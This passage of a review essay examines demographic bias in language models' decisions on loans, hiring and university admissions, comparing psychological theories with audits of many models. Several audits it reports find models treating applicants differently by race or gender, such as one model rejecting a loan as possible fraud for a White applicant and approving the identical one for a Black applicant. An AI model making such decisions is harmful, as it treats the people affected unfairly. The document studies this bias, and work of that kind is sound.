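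Shifting standards theory expects direct comparison to expose a stereotype that separate ratings conceal. Research on decision-making suggests the opposite effect. In this account, someone who sees only one candidate has no reference point and falls back on stereotypes, while seeing a second candidate provides a reference point and draws attention to actual performance. *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* (2026) applies this reasoning to universities and found smaller racial disparities when evaluators considered candidates together.

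Good experiments show that a subjective scale can conceal a stereotype. The evidence is weaker for the other half of the theory, that people favor a group on the shortlist and disfavor it in the final choice. That claim rests mainly on simulations, and callbacks from real employers contradict it for race unless a callback counts as a scarce place.

### Predictions by response format

The theory describes people, but it may also apply to language models, because they learn from text whose writers have already shifted their standards. If writers say "brilliant" more readily of people they expect less of, a model that reproduces their usage will do the same, whether or not it has anything like an expectation.

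The table below lists predictions, derived from the theory and the experiments above, for a group that the model associates with less of the quality being judged. For competence, the student ratings in the previous section suggest that these groups are women and applicants who are Black, older or disabled. People expect more warmth from women than from men, so the gender predictions reverse for jobs that mainly call for warmth.

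| Response format | Lending | Admissions | Hiring | Group expected to do worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective rating | How good a borrower | How strong a candidate | How competent | Favored, or less disfavored than on a common scale |
| Early screening | Send to a loan officer | Keep for a second reading | Put on the shortlist | Favored |
| Ranking | Order by credit risk | Order for places | Order for the job | Disfavored |
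| Final choice | Approve the loan | Offer a place | Hire | Disfavored |
| Sum of money | Size of the loan | Size of a scholarship | Salary | Disfavored |

The predictions for rankings and sums of money are the strongest, because both are clearly common scales. The prediction for early screening is the weakest, given the field experiments on callbacks. A single loan approval is also hard to classify. Loans are less scarce than jobs, because a lender can approve everyone who qualifies. But each approval puts money at risk, which suggests a confirming standard.

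The table is the same for lending, admissions and hiring because the theory has no term for the domain. It predicts a difference between them only where they use different response formats, which they often do in practice. An auditor might ask for a loan amount in lending and a shortlist in hiring, find women disfavored in lending and favored in hiring, and attribute the contrast to the domains. The theory predicts that the contrast would disappear if the auditor requested the same format in both. The exception is a group whose stereotype differs by domain. For example, a model might expect older people to be worse at learning new software but not at repaying a loan. Auditors need to specify such exceptions before the test, because otherwise they could use them to explain away any result.

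The cleanest test is to ask one model for both a subjective rating and a common-scale answer, such as a salary, on the same applications. The equations imply that the gap on the common scale minus the gap in ratings equals κ(*m*₁ − *m*₂), which should be negative when group 1 is the one expected to do worse. Both gaps must be in comparable units, such as standard deviations. If the salary gap were −0.20, a rating gap of +0.05 would support the theory, while a rating gap of −0.30 would count against it. Two equal gaps would also count against it if they were measured precisely enough to rule out a meaningful difference.

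A rating gap near zero is weak support for the theory, even when the salary gap is large. Crowding at the top of the rating scale, as in Chupilkin's hiring test, can shrink a gap without any shift in standards. Crowding is much less likely to reverse a gap, so it would be better evidence if ratings favored one group and salaries favored the other.

If a model favors women in salaries and rankings too, the assumption that it expects less of them is probably wrong. If the advantage comes from expecting more of women, the model would rate them against a higher standard, so the equations predict a smaller advantage in ratings than in salaries. An equal advantage in every format would suggest a general preference for women, which shifting standards cannot explain.

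## Experiments that test the same models in several decision domains

A lending audit and a hiring audit usually differ in their models, cues and response formats as well as in the kind of decision, so any of these could explain why their results disagree. Testing the same models in several domains rules out most of the explanations other than the kind of decision. Two large studies did this. In both, the models favored women over men, and Black or other minority applicants over White ones, in nearly every domain, which is mostly the reverse of what the stereotype content model predicted.

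### Hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The résumés were all for the same software engineering job at Meta, and the loan and university applications were synthetic. For each application, the model reasoned in writing and then accepted or rejected the applicant.

OpenAI's o3 model, not the researchers, proposed the attributes to test. It read 30 applications from each domain, without seeing any decisions, and looked for attributes that might sway a biased reader. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasized the attribute and one that removed or reversed it. To signal race, for example, it changed names or added membership in Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity.

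Rewrites like these can change more than the intended attribute. GPT-5.2 therefore rated up to 100 pairs per attribute on how cleanly they isolated it, and the researchers discarded any attribute if fewer than three-quarters of its pairs scored 4 or 5 out of 5. This removed 235 of 556 attributes, including age in hiring, because GPT-4.1-mini had made applicants look older by giving them jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave them more experience. The check was fairly rough, since one researcher's hand ratings of 75 pairs differed from GPT-5.2's by 0.91 points on average. A fraternity membership might also impress a recruiter for reasons other than race.

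For each remaining attribute, the researchers ran McNemar's test and divided the usual 5 percent significance threshold by the number of attributes tested. They were looking for influences that models leave out of their explanations, so they also had GPT-5-mini read the models' written reasoning. They dropped an attribute if a model cited it as a reason in more than 30 percent of its answers, either to the original applications or to the pairs where its decision changed. To check the whole procedure, they planted 40 secret preferences in the instructions of Google's Gemma 3. The procedure found 34 of them and correctly identified the direction of each.

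In one loan pair, a janitor named Andre Thompson reported an income of $156,564. When the application listed him as Caucasian, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 described the income as implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application listed him as African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved him. This pair alone is weak evidence, because the model answered each version only once and its answers vary from run to run. But over 1,490 pairs, Claude approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often.

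The procedure found 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points. Excluding xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which the researchers treated separately, it found 22 gender effects, all favoring women, and 21 race or ethnicity effects, all favoring minorities, though one of the 21 concerns religion rather than race or ethnicity.

These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. The procedure often tested several versions of the same contrast, such as a new first name and swapped pronouns, and counted each separately. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for four of the gender effects in hiring. The 22 gender effects come from only 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, and the 21 race or ethnicity effects come from 10. The models also received the same applications, and two of the six are different sizes of Gemma 3.

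Counted once each, all six models favored women in at least one domain, and five favored minorities (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no race effect). If the direction were a coin toss for each model, six models would all agree about 3 percent of the time, and five would all agree about 6 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the pattern extends to other models, though much weaker than it would appear from the 22 to 0 count. McNemar's test separately supports the effects within these six models.

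Some of the repeated versions emphasized that the applicant was male and others that the applicant was female. The models favored women in both cases, so they were not just favoring whichever gender was emphasized.

### What the filter removes

Dropping the attributes that models mention suits a study of hidden influences, but it leaves large gaps in a study of which groups the models favor. In admissions, this filter removed 62 or 63 of 79 attributes for each of the six models other than Grok before the researchers compared any pairs. It also removed some of the largest effects. In hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and living in the employer's city raised it by 20, but the models openly gave both as reasons.

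The results would therefore omit a model's bias against disabled applicants if it cited their disability as the reason for rejecting them. The 22 to 0 count also does not rule out a preference for men that a model states openly. Gemma 3 27B has no reported race effect in hiring because it mentioned race, not because it treated the groups alike.

Grok mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 percent of its answers to unmodified university applications, compared with 6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It inferred from the name Shanice that an applicant was probably an underrepresented minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value", but judged that another applicant's Vietnamese heritage gave no such boost. In loan decisions, Grok also noted applicants' demographics but called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

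Grok's stated reasons suggest that it favored some minorities in admissions, but the filter removed those effects, so their direction and size are unknown. Stated reasons can also be incomplete, since Grok approved women's loans 2.1 points more often than men's without citing gender. Still, its reasons suggest that it has a view of what counts as a merit in each domain, which neither theory includes. Human institutions draw similar distinctions, and a model could have learned them from text. If so, which group a model favors could depend on the domain even if its stereotypes are the same everywhere.

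### Credit, hiring and rental housing

Chupilkin covers more models, 18 from 12 developers, and reports every effect, including those a model would not have mentioned. The models scored applications for a $10,000 consumer loan, a final interview for an operations manager job and a one-bedroom apartment. Each model rated all 32 profiles ten times per domain, for a total of 17,280 ratings. The table shows the average effect of each attribute in points out of 100, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

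| Comparison | Credit | Hiring | Rental housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | +0.53 (0.26 to 0.81) | +0.37 (0.17 to 0.57) | +0.72 (0.43 to 1.02) |
| Black minus White | +0.94 (0.31 to 1.58) | +1.14 (0.67 to 1.61) | +1.62 (1.20 to 2.04) |
| Old minus young | −0.41 (−0.71 to −0.10) | −0.38 (−0.59 to −0.17) | −0.09 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Non-Western minus Western citizen | −0.61 (−1.27 to 0.06) | +0.20 (0.03 to 0.38) | −0.03 (−0.78 to 0.72) |
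| Degree minus no degree | +1.54 (0.66 to 2.42) | +2.13 (1.41 to 2.85) | +1.22 (0.14 to 2.29) |

For gender and race, the results for most individual models pointed in the same direction as the averages. Women scored higher in 16 of the 18 models in credit and in 17 in each of the other domains. Black applicants scored higher in 14 models in credit and in all 18 in hiring and rental housing. Many of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, especially for gender, where only 8 to 10 models per domain significantly favored women. The models varied more on age and citizenship.

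There were a few exceptions. Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black credit applicants below White ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rated apartment applicants with degrees below those without.

Chupilkin's title refers to White men without degrees, who had the lowest average of the eight combinations of gender, race and education in every domain. Their low averages seem to be the sum of the three separate effects. Half the profiles are men, half are White and half lack a degree, so if the effects simply add, this group should score below the overall average by half of each effect. That gives 75.8 in credit, 92.9 in hiring and 86.7 in rental housing. The actual averages were 75.9, 92.7 and 86.6, so any extra penalty for the combination is small.

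*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, gave 11 models and about 500 people per task the same descriptions of job applicants, prospective tenants and others. The models were less willing to hire men than women. Llama and Mistral models favored African Americans over White applicants in hiring, while Qwen models slightly disfavored them. The human respondents showed no significant gender or race effect in hiring. As landlords, they were less willing to invite transgender applicants to a viewing than men who were not transgender, whereas most of the tuned models rated transgender women higher than those men.

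Both people and models were less willing to invite a waiter than a civil engineer, although the difference was close to zero in one tuned model. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger socially acceptable answers that models learned in tuning, while ordinary words such as "waiter" do not. They did not test this directly. Explicit words also can't be the whole explanation, because several of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found came from changing only a name.

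### Results against the stereotype content predictions

The jobs in the two studies, software engineer and operations manager, are closer to the technical job in the earlier table of predictions than to the care job. The table below compares the predicted group with the group the models favored.

| Comparison | Predicted | Lending | Admissions | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men | Women | Women | Women |
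| Black and White applicants | White | Black | Black or minority | Black |
| Disabled and nondisabled applicants | Nondisabled | No result | No result | No result |
| Older and younger applicants | Younger | Younger | No result | Younger |

The admissions results come only from Arcuschin and colleagues, and the age results only from Chupilkin. For gender and race, both studies found that models favored the same groups in lending and hiring, although four of Chupilkin's 18 models did not favor Black applicants in lending.

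The theory's predictions about gender were wrong in all three domains. Someone defending the theory could give more weight to warmth, which is conceivable for admissions but hard to believe when deciding whether to interview a software engineer. We can't compare care jobs with technical ones from either study, since each used only one job.

The prediction fails more seriously on race, because no positive weights can make it correct. The favorable stereotype of Black professionals that Fiske and colleagues reported could remove a disadvantage but would not create an advantage. Black men without degrees also scored above White men without degrees in all three of Chupilkin's domains.

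The shifting standards theory could explain Chupilkin's ratings, which use a subjective scale, but not the loan and admissions decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues collected. Those decisions were final choices, and for final choices the theory predicts a disadvantage for Black applicants.

Age is the only comparison in the table that the stereotype content model predicted correctly. The effects were about 0.4 points in both credit and hiring, and their intervals exclude zero. Disability would have been a stronger test because the prediction for it hardly depends on the weights, but Chupilkin did not vary it, and Arcuschin and colleagues report no effect for it.

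The theory can also be used to make predictions for citizenship and education. According to *Warmth and competence stereotypes about immigrant groups in Germany*, people often see immigrants as cold and incompetent, although this varies with the country of origin. In-Mind's *Social Judgment* places US citizens high on both traits. Western citizens should therefore have the advantage, but they were ahead only in credit, where the interval includes zero. The groups also match only loosely, because "non-Western" covers most of the world and the stereotype studies mostly concern particular groups.

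According to the theory, people infer competence from status, so applicants with degrees should do better, and they did in all three domains. This is weak support for the theory, because an employer might value a degree without holding any stereotype. But together with the result for waiters, it suggests that the models respond to signs of status roughly as the theory predicts. Their decisions differ from its predictions mainly on race and gender.

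The models do not seem to have treated applications as appeals for help either. The weights from Jenkins and colleagues' money game predict the right direction for women but the wrong one for older applicants and for Black applicants. A rule that models favor groups that usually face discrimination would predict better than either set of weights, although it would also be wrong about older applicants.

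Overcorrection during training would fit that rule. Arcuschin and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, but they did not test base models. Their closest test was a loan experiment on two models tuned from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, the second of which had further training in reasoning. Both favored minority applicants, but only QwQ had an unmentioned preference for women. This shows that a gender preference can vary with later training, but not what the base model would have done.

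### Does the direction depend on the domain?

In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, four combinations of model and group showed an effect in every domain, so the effects can be compared across domains within the same model. The figures are percentage points in favor of the named group. Where a cell has several figures, they come from different versions of the contrast.

| Model and favored group | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
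|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, women | 2.9 | 2.7, 2.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1, women | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 | 1.5, 1.7 | 2.6, 2.7 |
| QwQ-32B, women | 3.1, 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, minority applicants | 3.0, 3.7 | 3.7, 6.0 | 4.6 |

The effects have the same direction in every domain but vary in size, and the advantage for women looks smallest in loans. Part of this variation probably comes from the number of applications. There were 2,500 loan applications and only 1,336 résumés, so an effect of 1.5 points could reach significance in loans, whereas a similar effect in hiring would probably have gone undetected. Stopping a test as soon as the evidence is strong also tends to exaggerate the effect, and the researchers stopped QwQ's admissions test early.

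Their intervals are also wide. Claude's effect is 6.0 points in loans, with an interval from 2.7 to 9.3, which covers most of the interval for its 3.7-point effect in hiring (1.9 to 5.4). Seventeen of the 52 effects have intervals that include zero, although all of them passed McNemar's test. This seems to be because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. The test is the better guide to direction here, and the intervals are a reason not to rank the domains by effect size.

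Smaller samples can also make domains appear to differ. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in hiring and two of them also in lending and medical triage. Scores differed significantly between groups in four combinations of model and prompt, all in hiring. In each, names associated with White men scored lowest, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. No difference in lending was significant, but the lending test used 12 profiles and the hiring test 24. On the original 12 hiring profiles, none of the four differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Only one of the four came from a model also tested in lending.

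A strict significance threshold can also make a preference seem to depend on the task. Arcuschin and colleagues tested Gemma 2 on loan decisions because an earlier study had found strong demographic preferences in the model's debates and career advice. They found no significant demographic effect, which they take as a sign that the preferences depend on the task. But women were ahead by 2.2 points, with a p-value of 0.003. This result missed significance because the test covered 281 attributes, which lowered the threshold to about 0.0002.

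Small effects also need to be compared with the effects of changes that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (2026) varied the race, age and gender of the person concerned in 70 decision scenarios. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favorable answer by 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but no demographic change had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing the prompt. This is a good reason to doubt a preference measured with a single wording, but a weaker reason to doubt one that recurs across models and wordings, because paraphrasing should not favor the same group each time. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran found that minority applicants still had a rating advantage in a test spanning hiring, lending and medical triage, at about half the size an earlier benchmark had reported.

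All six of Chupilkin's intervals for gender and race exclude zero on the same side, which is fairly firm evidence that the models' average preference did not change direction between credit, hiring and rental housing. The differences in size are less certain. The race effect is 0.68 points larger in rental housing than in credit, but treating the two estimates as independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. Hiring ratings were also crowded near 100, which may have shrunk the effects in that domain.

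Citizenship is the only attribute whose average might change direction between domains. Non-Western citizens scored 0.61 points lower in credit and 0.20 points higher in hiring. On the same assumption of independence, the interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 1.5 points, so the domain may well matter. But this is the clearest of 15 such comparisons, and 15 independent comparisons would produce a result at least this clear by chance about a quarter of the time. Even a real difference would not establish a reversal, because the true effect in credit could be zero.

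Claude Sonnet 5 is a better candidate because it rated Black applicants lower in credit but higher in hiring and rental housing. An average over 18 models would hide such a reversal. However, the reversal is one exception among 54 combinations of model and domain, picked out after the results were in, and it rests on 320 credit ratings of a single application with different demographic details. Repeating the test with other loan applications and wordings would show whether the reversal occurs in lending generally or only with that prompt.

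## Audits of hiring, lending and admissions taken singly

Most audits cover only one kind of decision. They are hard to compare with one another, but they include older models, and outcomes such as interest rates, that the two multi-domain studies left out. Their results can also be compared with records of what employers, lenders and universities do. This helps test an alternative to both psychological theories, that language models have learned from text how people decide in each domain and copy it. If so, models should favor White applicants in hiring, as employers do. They might favor Black applicants in admissions, where US universities could consider race until the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 2023.

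### Hiring

Gao and colleagues modeled their audit on a field experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao's team used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

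GPT-3.5, released in May 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. All 13 later models favored Black names, by between 0.14 and 3.01 points, but only seven of these gaps remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women, nine of them significantly after correction.

The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap means the model favored White names or men, and a dagger marks a gap whose 95 percent interval includes zero.

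| Model and release date | Callback rate | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, November 2024 | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
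| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in tuning, and suggest that better tuning is now bringing models back to neutrality. On race, OpenAI's four models fit this explanation. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest preference for Black names, so the return to neutrality is not general. Only GPT-3.5 provides evidence of an earlier preference for White names.

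They also suggest that one mechanism shifted both preferences, because models with a larger race gap tend to have a larger gender gap in the same direction. This pattern too depends on GPT-3.5. The correlation, calculated from the published gaps, is 0.31 across the 13 models with both results and −0.07 without GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no clear race preference, so if tuning produced both preferences, it did not shift them by similar amounts in every model.

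GPT-3.5 favored White names over Black ones by 2.12 points, close to the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers, but it resembles a human employer less than these figures suggest. It called back 91 percent of candidates, whereas employers in the 2004 résumé experiment called back about 6.5 percent. At such a high callback rate, the gap means that GPT-3.5 called back Black names only about 2 percent less often than White ones, though it rejected them about a quarter more often. GPT-3.5 also favored men, whereas women's names received about as many callbacks as men's in the experiments that Gallo and colleagues collected.

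### The wording of the job advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the job advertisement as well as the candidate. They wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair sharing a job title. One version used inclusive phrases such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome". The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", in the style of language that the sociologist Lauren Rivera had documented in interviews at elite firms. Six small open models played a recruitment agent and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. The models received the candidate's race and almost no other information about the candidate.

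| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Stressing cultural fit in the advertisement nearly removed a Black advantage of 1.29 points, but White candidates still had the lowest average score. Only Mistral showed a clear reversal, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under that wording. The average gap did reverse when the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in the job. Black personas were 0.37 points more interested than White ones under inclusive wording and 0.54 points less interested under the cultural-fit wording. When the prompt gave no race, switching from inclusive to cultural-fit wording lowered interest by 0.73 points, about the same as the 0.68-point drop for White personas and less than half the 1.60-point drop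 for Black ones.

These scores don't show whom an employer would choose. A recruitment agent could sensibly recommend more strongly to a Black candidate an employer that welcomes underrepresented candidates, and hesitate to recommend one that wants everybody to fit in. The bare profiles probably also enlarged the effects, because they gave the models little information besides race. The study is good evidence that context can change a group preference, but weaker evidence about selection.

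The gender experiment is relevant to the stereotype content model, which predicts that women do better in jobs that call for warmth. Half of the experiment's 40 advertisements were for jobs such as sales strategist and used the language of competition and dominance, while the rest were for jobs such as patient care coordinator and used the language of cooperation. Men scored slightly higher than women for the competitive jobs (6.85 against 6.72), and women scored higher for the cooperative ones (7.53 against 7.11).

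This is the predicted pattern, but the support is limited. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested whether each gender's scores changed with the advertisement, and only women's scores changed significantly. They did not test women against men, so the men's small lead may be noise. The effect also disappeared when the models were given only the job titles, but remained when they were given only the descriptions. If the models were matching stereotypes to jobs, a title like "Regional Director" should have had some effect. They seem to have responded mainly to the wording of the descriptions.

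Race and gender may also interact. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found no sign of this among their job seekers, but they cite an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models, including GPT-4o, gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. The race gaps in the table from Gao and colleagues are averaged over men and women, so they could hide this difference.

### Lending

In the oldest lending results, models treated Black applicants less favorably than White ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment on eight models that newer ones have long since replaced. The researchers took 1,000 real US mortgage applications, labeled the applicant Black or White, and set the credit score at 640, 715 or 790. The models had to approve or deny each loan and choose an interest rate from a list.

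GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than White ones and charged them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced approvals by as much. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 points.

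All eight models charged Black applicants more than White applicants. Approvals varied, partly because Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than White applicants, and gave a usable answer for only 74 percent of Black applicants, compared with almost all White applicants. It often objected to the mention of race when the researchers did not limit the length of its replies.

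These results fit the stereotype content model better than the newer results do. The theory predicted an advantage for White and younger applicants in lending. GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them 17 basis points more. The theory also predicted an advantage for men, but Bowen and colleagues found no significant gender difference.

Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" was enough to eliminate its racial gap in loan approvals and reduce the gap in interest rates to 14 basis points.

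*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models from mid-2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the models saw a full financial profile, all five charged Black applicants more on average, by 5 to 32 basis points. When they saw only race and a credit score, four still did, but Command R charged Black applicants 97 basis points less.

Even a single model could favor different groups depending on the outcome measured and the role it played. Given only race and a credit score, Mistral offered Black applicants with poor credit higher interest rates than White ones, but was more confident about approving the Black applicants. It charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants when playing a White loan officer, and 37 basis points less when playing a Black one.

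The audits from 2026 found no general penalty for Black applicants. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, Gemma 3's approvals hardly differed by race, and the loan decisions and ratings in the two multi-domain studies mostly favored Black or minority applicants. But none of these studies tested interest rates, where results were most consistent across the 2024 models, so it is unclear whether newer models still give Black borrowers higher rates.

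Chupilkin also used a fairly safe application. The borrower had held the same full-time job for three years, had $5,000 in savings and had missed no payments in five years. If the penalty falls mainly on weak applicants, as it did in 2024, a test using this application could have missed it. Tripathy and Buckmann covered a wide range of credit scores, so this objection applies less to their result, though it concerns only one model.

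Lenders may also use models for tasks that come before the decision. *MortarBench* (2026) tested seven models on identifying which bank deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. They flagged deposits from English names in 15.7 percent of cases and deposits from non-English names in 74.0 percent. Four of the models flagged all 120 deposits from Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese names. The question invites guessing from names, and a flagged deposit is not a rejection. But if a lender asked for extra documents whenever a model flagged a deposit, applicants with such names would face more obstacles even if final approvals were equal.

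Real mortgage records contain no matched pairs, so researchers compare applicants with similar finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After the study accounted for credit scores, debts and the recommendations of race-blind underwriting software, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained, compared with about 8 in a similar study of the early 1990s. The gap in interest rates in 2018 and 2019 was 1 basis point.

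They argue that even the 2 points overstate unequal treatment, because the gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders. This suggests that stricter lenders were reacting to risks missing from the data. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, found similar gaps of 2.7 points in denials and 1.0 basis point in rates for standard home purchase loans after similar adjustments. They do not treat the remaining gaps as proof of discrimination, but they calculate that a single missing factor as informative as the credit score could not explain the gap in approvals.

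*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2024) found that gaps in access persist even among applicants to the same loan officer, while gaps in cost are nearly zero. In recent lending decisions made by humans, Black applicants therefore seem to face a small disadvantage in approvals and almost none in price.

Other kinds of lending may differ. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* examined roughly 80,000 personal loans and found that a conventional scoring algorithm gave Black borrowers and men relatively favorable prices. The algorithm underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women.

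### Admissions

Admissions has the least evidence on race and gender, and its largest audit concerns social class. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on 30,000 synthetic applicants to 60 US universities. At equal academic performance, applicants who qualified for an application fee waiver, a sign of low family income, had 1.86 to 5.87 times the odds of admission of those who did not. Applicants whose parents had not attended college also had an advantage. At the most selective universities, Google's Gemma 2 admitted 27 percent of the strongest applicants from the most disadvantaged fifth, more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the most privileged fifth.

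Indirect signs of wealth had the opposite effect. Each one-fifth step up in neighborhood income raised an applicant's odds of admission by 3 to 8 percent, and private school applicants had a slight advantage over public school ones. The stereotype content model predicts that signs of status help, which was true of these indirect cues but not of the explicit ones. This contrast would fit Weeber and colleagues' idea that tuned models give socially acceptable answers to explicit group words. A simpler explanation is that universities tell admissions readers to consider hardship, which is explicit in a fee waiver but not in a postal code.

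*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) got the opposite result by asking for code. Eleven models had to write a function that scored university applicants on a list of attributes, including their parents' income and education. Most gave more points for rich parents and for parents with a PhD. The prompts described no particular applicant whose hardship might count in their favor, so the models may have treated the parents' income and degrees as ordinary qualifications. The same test showed less bias on gender and race than on parents' income and education.

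The main evidence on race and gender is still the test by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which every effect that appeared favored women and minority applicants. Other education studies give reason to expect exceptions. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found large differences between six leading models in school counseling. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests of student selection in which the direction of the preference changed between versions of a model.

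Data on human admissions decisions from before the 2023 ruling are also limited. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) analyzed 11,242 applications to Texas Tech's medical school in 2021 and 2022. The school admitted 6.5 percent of White applicants, 5.2 percent of Asian applicants, 4.4 percent of Hispanic applicants and 3.0 percent of Black applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower grades and test scores on average, so Puelz controlled for both when estimating the effect of race.

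He concludes that the school preferred Black and Hispanic applicants to similar White and Asian ones. His full model supports only part of this. In that model, the odds of admission for Asian applicants were 39 percent lower than for similar White applicants, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. The odds for Black applicants were 35 percent higher than for White ones, but the 95 percent interval runs from 11 percent lower to about twice as high. The Hispanic advantage is uncertain too, and there was no significant gender difference. The data omit essays, interviews and recommendations, and one medical school may not be typical.

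### Do models copy human practice?

The table compares the human records with the audits of models. The human entry for admissions comes from the Texas school alone.

| Domain | Human practice | Earliest models in the audits | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | White names favored, men and women about equal | White names and men favored | Black names and women mostly favored |
| Lending | White applicants slightly favored in approvals, almost no gap in rates | White applicants favored, especially in rates | No gap or Black applicants mostly favored in approvals, no test of rates |
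| Admissions | Asian applicants disfavored, Black advantage uncertain, no gender gap | Race and gender tested only in scoring code, with less bias than on parents' income and education | Women and minority applicants favored |

Copying human practice explains GPT-3.5's race preference in hiring but little else. It might explain why later models favor minority applicants in admissions, but not why the same models also favor them in hiring. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, favored minority applicants in hiring, lending and admissions, whereas a model that copied people should have favored White applicants for jobs and loans.

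Bowen and colleagues provide the most direct test. They took 1,000 real loans with known interest rates and repayment records, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to suggest rates without telling it the borrower's race. Its rates tracked those of the real lenders. Both the model and the lenders set higher average rates for Black borrowers, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for credit risk. When the researchers revealed the borrower's race, the model's suggested rates averaged 68 basis points higher for Black borrowers, and a significant gap remained after the same controls. Yet Black and White borrowers had fallen behind on their payments at similar rates. GPT-4 Turbo appears to have learned how lenders price risk and to have added a racial penalty that these lenders did not apply.

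Models might be copying older practice, since their training text covers decades in which lenders discriminated more. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap of 8.5 points is close to the gap of about 8 points that researchers found for the early 1990s, but this is probably a coincidence, because the gaps in the other models ranged from none to 9.8 points. Allowing for older practice also makes the explanation much harder to test, unless its supporters say in advance which period the models should copy.

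A more plausible version is that models copy the rules institutions profess rather than the decisions they make. That would fit the advantage for applicants with fee waivers and Grok's statement that race counts in admissions but is irrelevant to a loan. It does not explain why so many models favor women and Black applicants in hiring, where institutions usually profess equal treatment.

Copying might also describe what models learn before tuning. Checking this requires comparing base and tuned versions of the same model, such as the ten pairs that Bone and colleagues tested on hiring. Comparing GPT-3.5 with later models cannot settle it, because GPT-3.5 was already tuned.

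### Why the audits are hard to compare

The age of the models may explain why they generally favored White applicants in the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues but Black applicants in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. Most of the mortgage models date from 2023 and early 2024, and most of the hiring models are newer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was tested in both audits, favored White applicants each time.

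Llama 3.1 8B is a better candidate for a real difference between domains. It favored Black names by 3.01 points in hiring but, in Cook and Kazinnik's full-profile test, charged Black mortgage applicants 5 basis points more. But the rate gap is small, and the audits differ in cue and response format. Shifting standards theory predicts the same contrast from the response formats alone, since a callback is early screening and an interest rate is a sum of money.

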